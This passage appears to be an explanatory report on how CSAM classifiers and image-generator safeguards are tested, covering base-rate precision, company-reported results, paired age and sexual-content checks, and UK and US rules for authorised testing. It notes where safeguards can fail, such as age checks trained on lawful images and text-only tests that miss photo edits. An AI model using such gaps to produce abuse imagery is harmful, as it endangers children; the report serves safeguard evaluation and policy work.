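For half of its flags to be correct at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one acceptable image in 10,000. To be 95% confident that it had reached that level, a tester would need to run about 30,000 acceptable images without a single false alarm. The Sora test contained only 1,370 photographs of real adults. Acceptable images are legal to collect, so developers can solve this part of the problem with more work.

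OpenAI estimated that, on images users had uploaded, its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America reports that flagged images were therefore about twice as likely to be abusive, which is consistent with the estimate (1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.92). These online results show how much precision improved, but not what share of flagged images were abusive.

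As with Google's relative safety results, the same improvement could describe very different tools. If the old tool flagged 10,000 images to find 100 abusive ones, the new one would flag 5,200, and precision would rise from 1% to 1.9%. If the old tool flagged 200 images to find the same 100, precision would rise from 50% to 96%. Reviewers would have fifty times as many images to check in the first case. Finding "about the same number" also does not show how many abusive images both tools missed.

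Three companies that tried the classifier early reported their own results. At fal, which hosts AI models that make images and video, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM. The video company invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

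These figures can't be ranked because they measure different things. The first is the precision of the classifier's highest-confidence flags, the second depends on invideo AI's rules for banning users, and the third is recall for one kind of image. Precision on another platform could be much lower than 72% if abusive images were rarer there or the threshold were lower.

Human review limits the damage from false alarms. An organisation can use the classifier only if it has a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST offers free software for both tasks. But review takes time and exposes staff to disturbing images, so a platform with few reviewers may raise the threshold for flagging images and miss more abuse.

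Mistakes may soon have worse consequences in the UK. Rules that the regulator Ofcom completed in November 2026 would require large platforms to look for previously unseen CSAM in public posts. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that platforms would also have to permanently ban adults they found sharing it, with some exceptions. If Parliament approves the rules, they will take effect in February 2027. An innocent person could then lose their account and face a very serious accusation because of a false alarm that nobody reviewed.

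### What separate tests of age and sexual content leave out

Tests on past cases measure how well a classifier detects existing CSAM, but not how often an image generator would make new CSAM or whether its safeguards would block it. Developers must infer both from separate tests of age and sexual content, which provide only weak evidence.

Suppose an age classifier misses 2% of children, a sexual-content classifier misses 4% of sexual images, and the system blocks an image as CSAM only if both classifiers flag it. If those rates also held for abusive images, the system would miss between 4% and 6% of them, depending on how often both classifiers missed the same image.

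This approach is weak because it assumes that the classifiers' error rates would be the same on abusive images. The age classifier was trained on lawful pictures and may rely partly on clothing or surroundings as well as faces, while the sexual-content classifier was trained on pictures of adults. If the age classifier missed 20% of children in abusive images instead of 2%, the whole system would miss at least 20%, and testing each classifier separately would not reveal this.

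The risk from mistaking a child for an adult depends on the product's other rules. OpenAI bans almost all erotic images, so its sexual-content check can block an abusive image even if the system gets the age wrong. When a company allows sexual images of adults, as xAI did with Grok's "spicy mode", the age check may be the only safeguard against producing illegal images of children. The same age-detection score would therefore mean very different levels of risk at the two companies.

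Separate tests also can't show what the generator has learned. A model trained on data free of CSAM may still be able to produce it by combining what it learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult sexual images. For an open-weight model, testers would mainly want to measure that ability.

Checks on text are easier to test. A developer can send forbidden requests to a prompt filter disconnected from the image generator and count how many get through. But text-only tests, including xAI's child-safety test for Grok 4.6, don't cover edits of uploaded photographs or innocent requests that produce an abusive image.

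### Where the law allows direct tests

The UK has created a legal route to direct testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which became law on April 29, 2026, lets the government protect authorised testers from prosecution. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) details the proposal as ministers put it to Parliament.

Under the proposal, a tester could investigate whether someone had made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, such as a model fine-tuned by an offender, or whether an ordinary tool, such as a commercial image generator, could be used to create it. The defence extends to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, and Hanson wrote that it would also cover tests of whether a model gives advice on grooming children.

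Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees. They can also create an offence, punishable by a fine, for testers who break the conditions. Parliament must approve the regulations that set up the scheme, but not each authorisation. The government argued that the list of testers may need to change quickly and that the conditions are likely to be technical.

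Technology companies and child-safety charities could become authorised testers and examine models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The BBC also reported that some campaigners thought the government should do more. One gap is that the defence permits testing but does not require it, so a developer that would rather not know how its model performs can choose not to test it.

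The Act protects a tester only after the government has made the regulations and authorised that tester. Ministers are also bringing the Act into force in stages, and only certain provisions took effect on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026).

The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. According to the official text, the offence is not yet in force. The UK government says it is aimed at people who optimise models to produce abuse images, not at developers whose general-purpose models are misused. The offence has its own defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom. Other researchers who wanted to keep and study such a model would probably need the testing defence.

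An authorised laboratory could run the kind of test that OpenAI ran for Images 2.0, and report how often a model produced CSAM and how much of it each safeguard caught. But the test would create new abuse images, some of which might resemble real children. The laboratory could reduce the harm by having software grade the images and delete them at once, but people would still have to check a sample to know whether the software graded them correctly.

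A British authorisation is a defence only to British offences, so an American company that ran the same test in an American data centre would still have to comply with US law. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes changes to US state laws, which it describes as increasingly central to protecting children online. Under its proposals, state definitions of CSAM would explicitly cover AI-generated and digitally altered images, and the laws would encourage "rigorous and robust safety efforts by responsible providers".

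Those two aims can conflict. A state that extended its definition to every synthetic image, without an exception for authorised tests, would make offenders easier to prosecute but would also increase the legal risk for a developer testing whether its model can produce such images. The EU's new ban adds to the pressure to test, because a test would provide the most direct evidence that a company's safety measures are reasonable, but many companies still can't lawfully run one.
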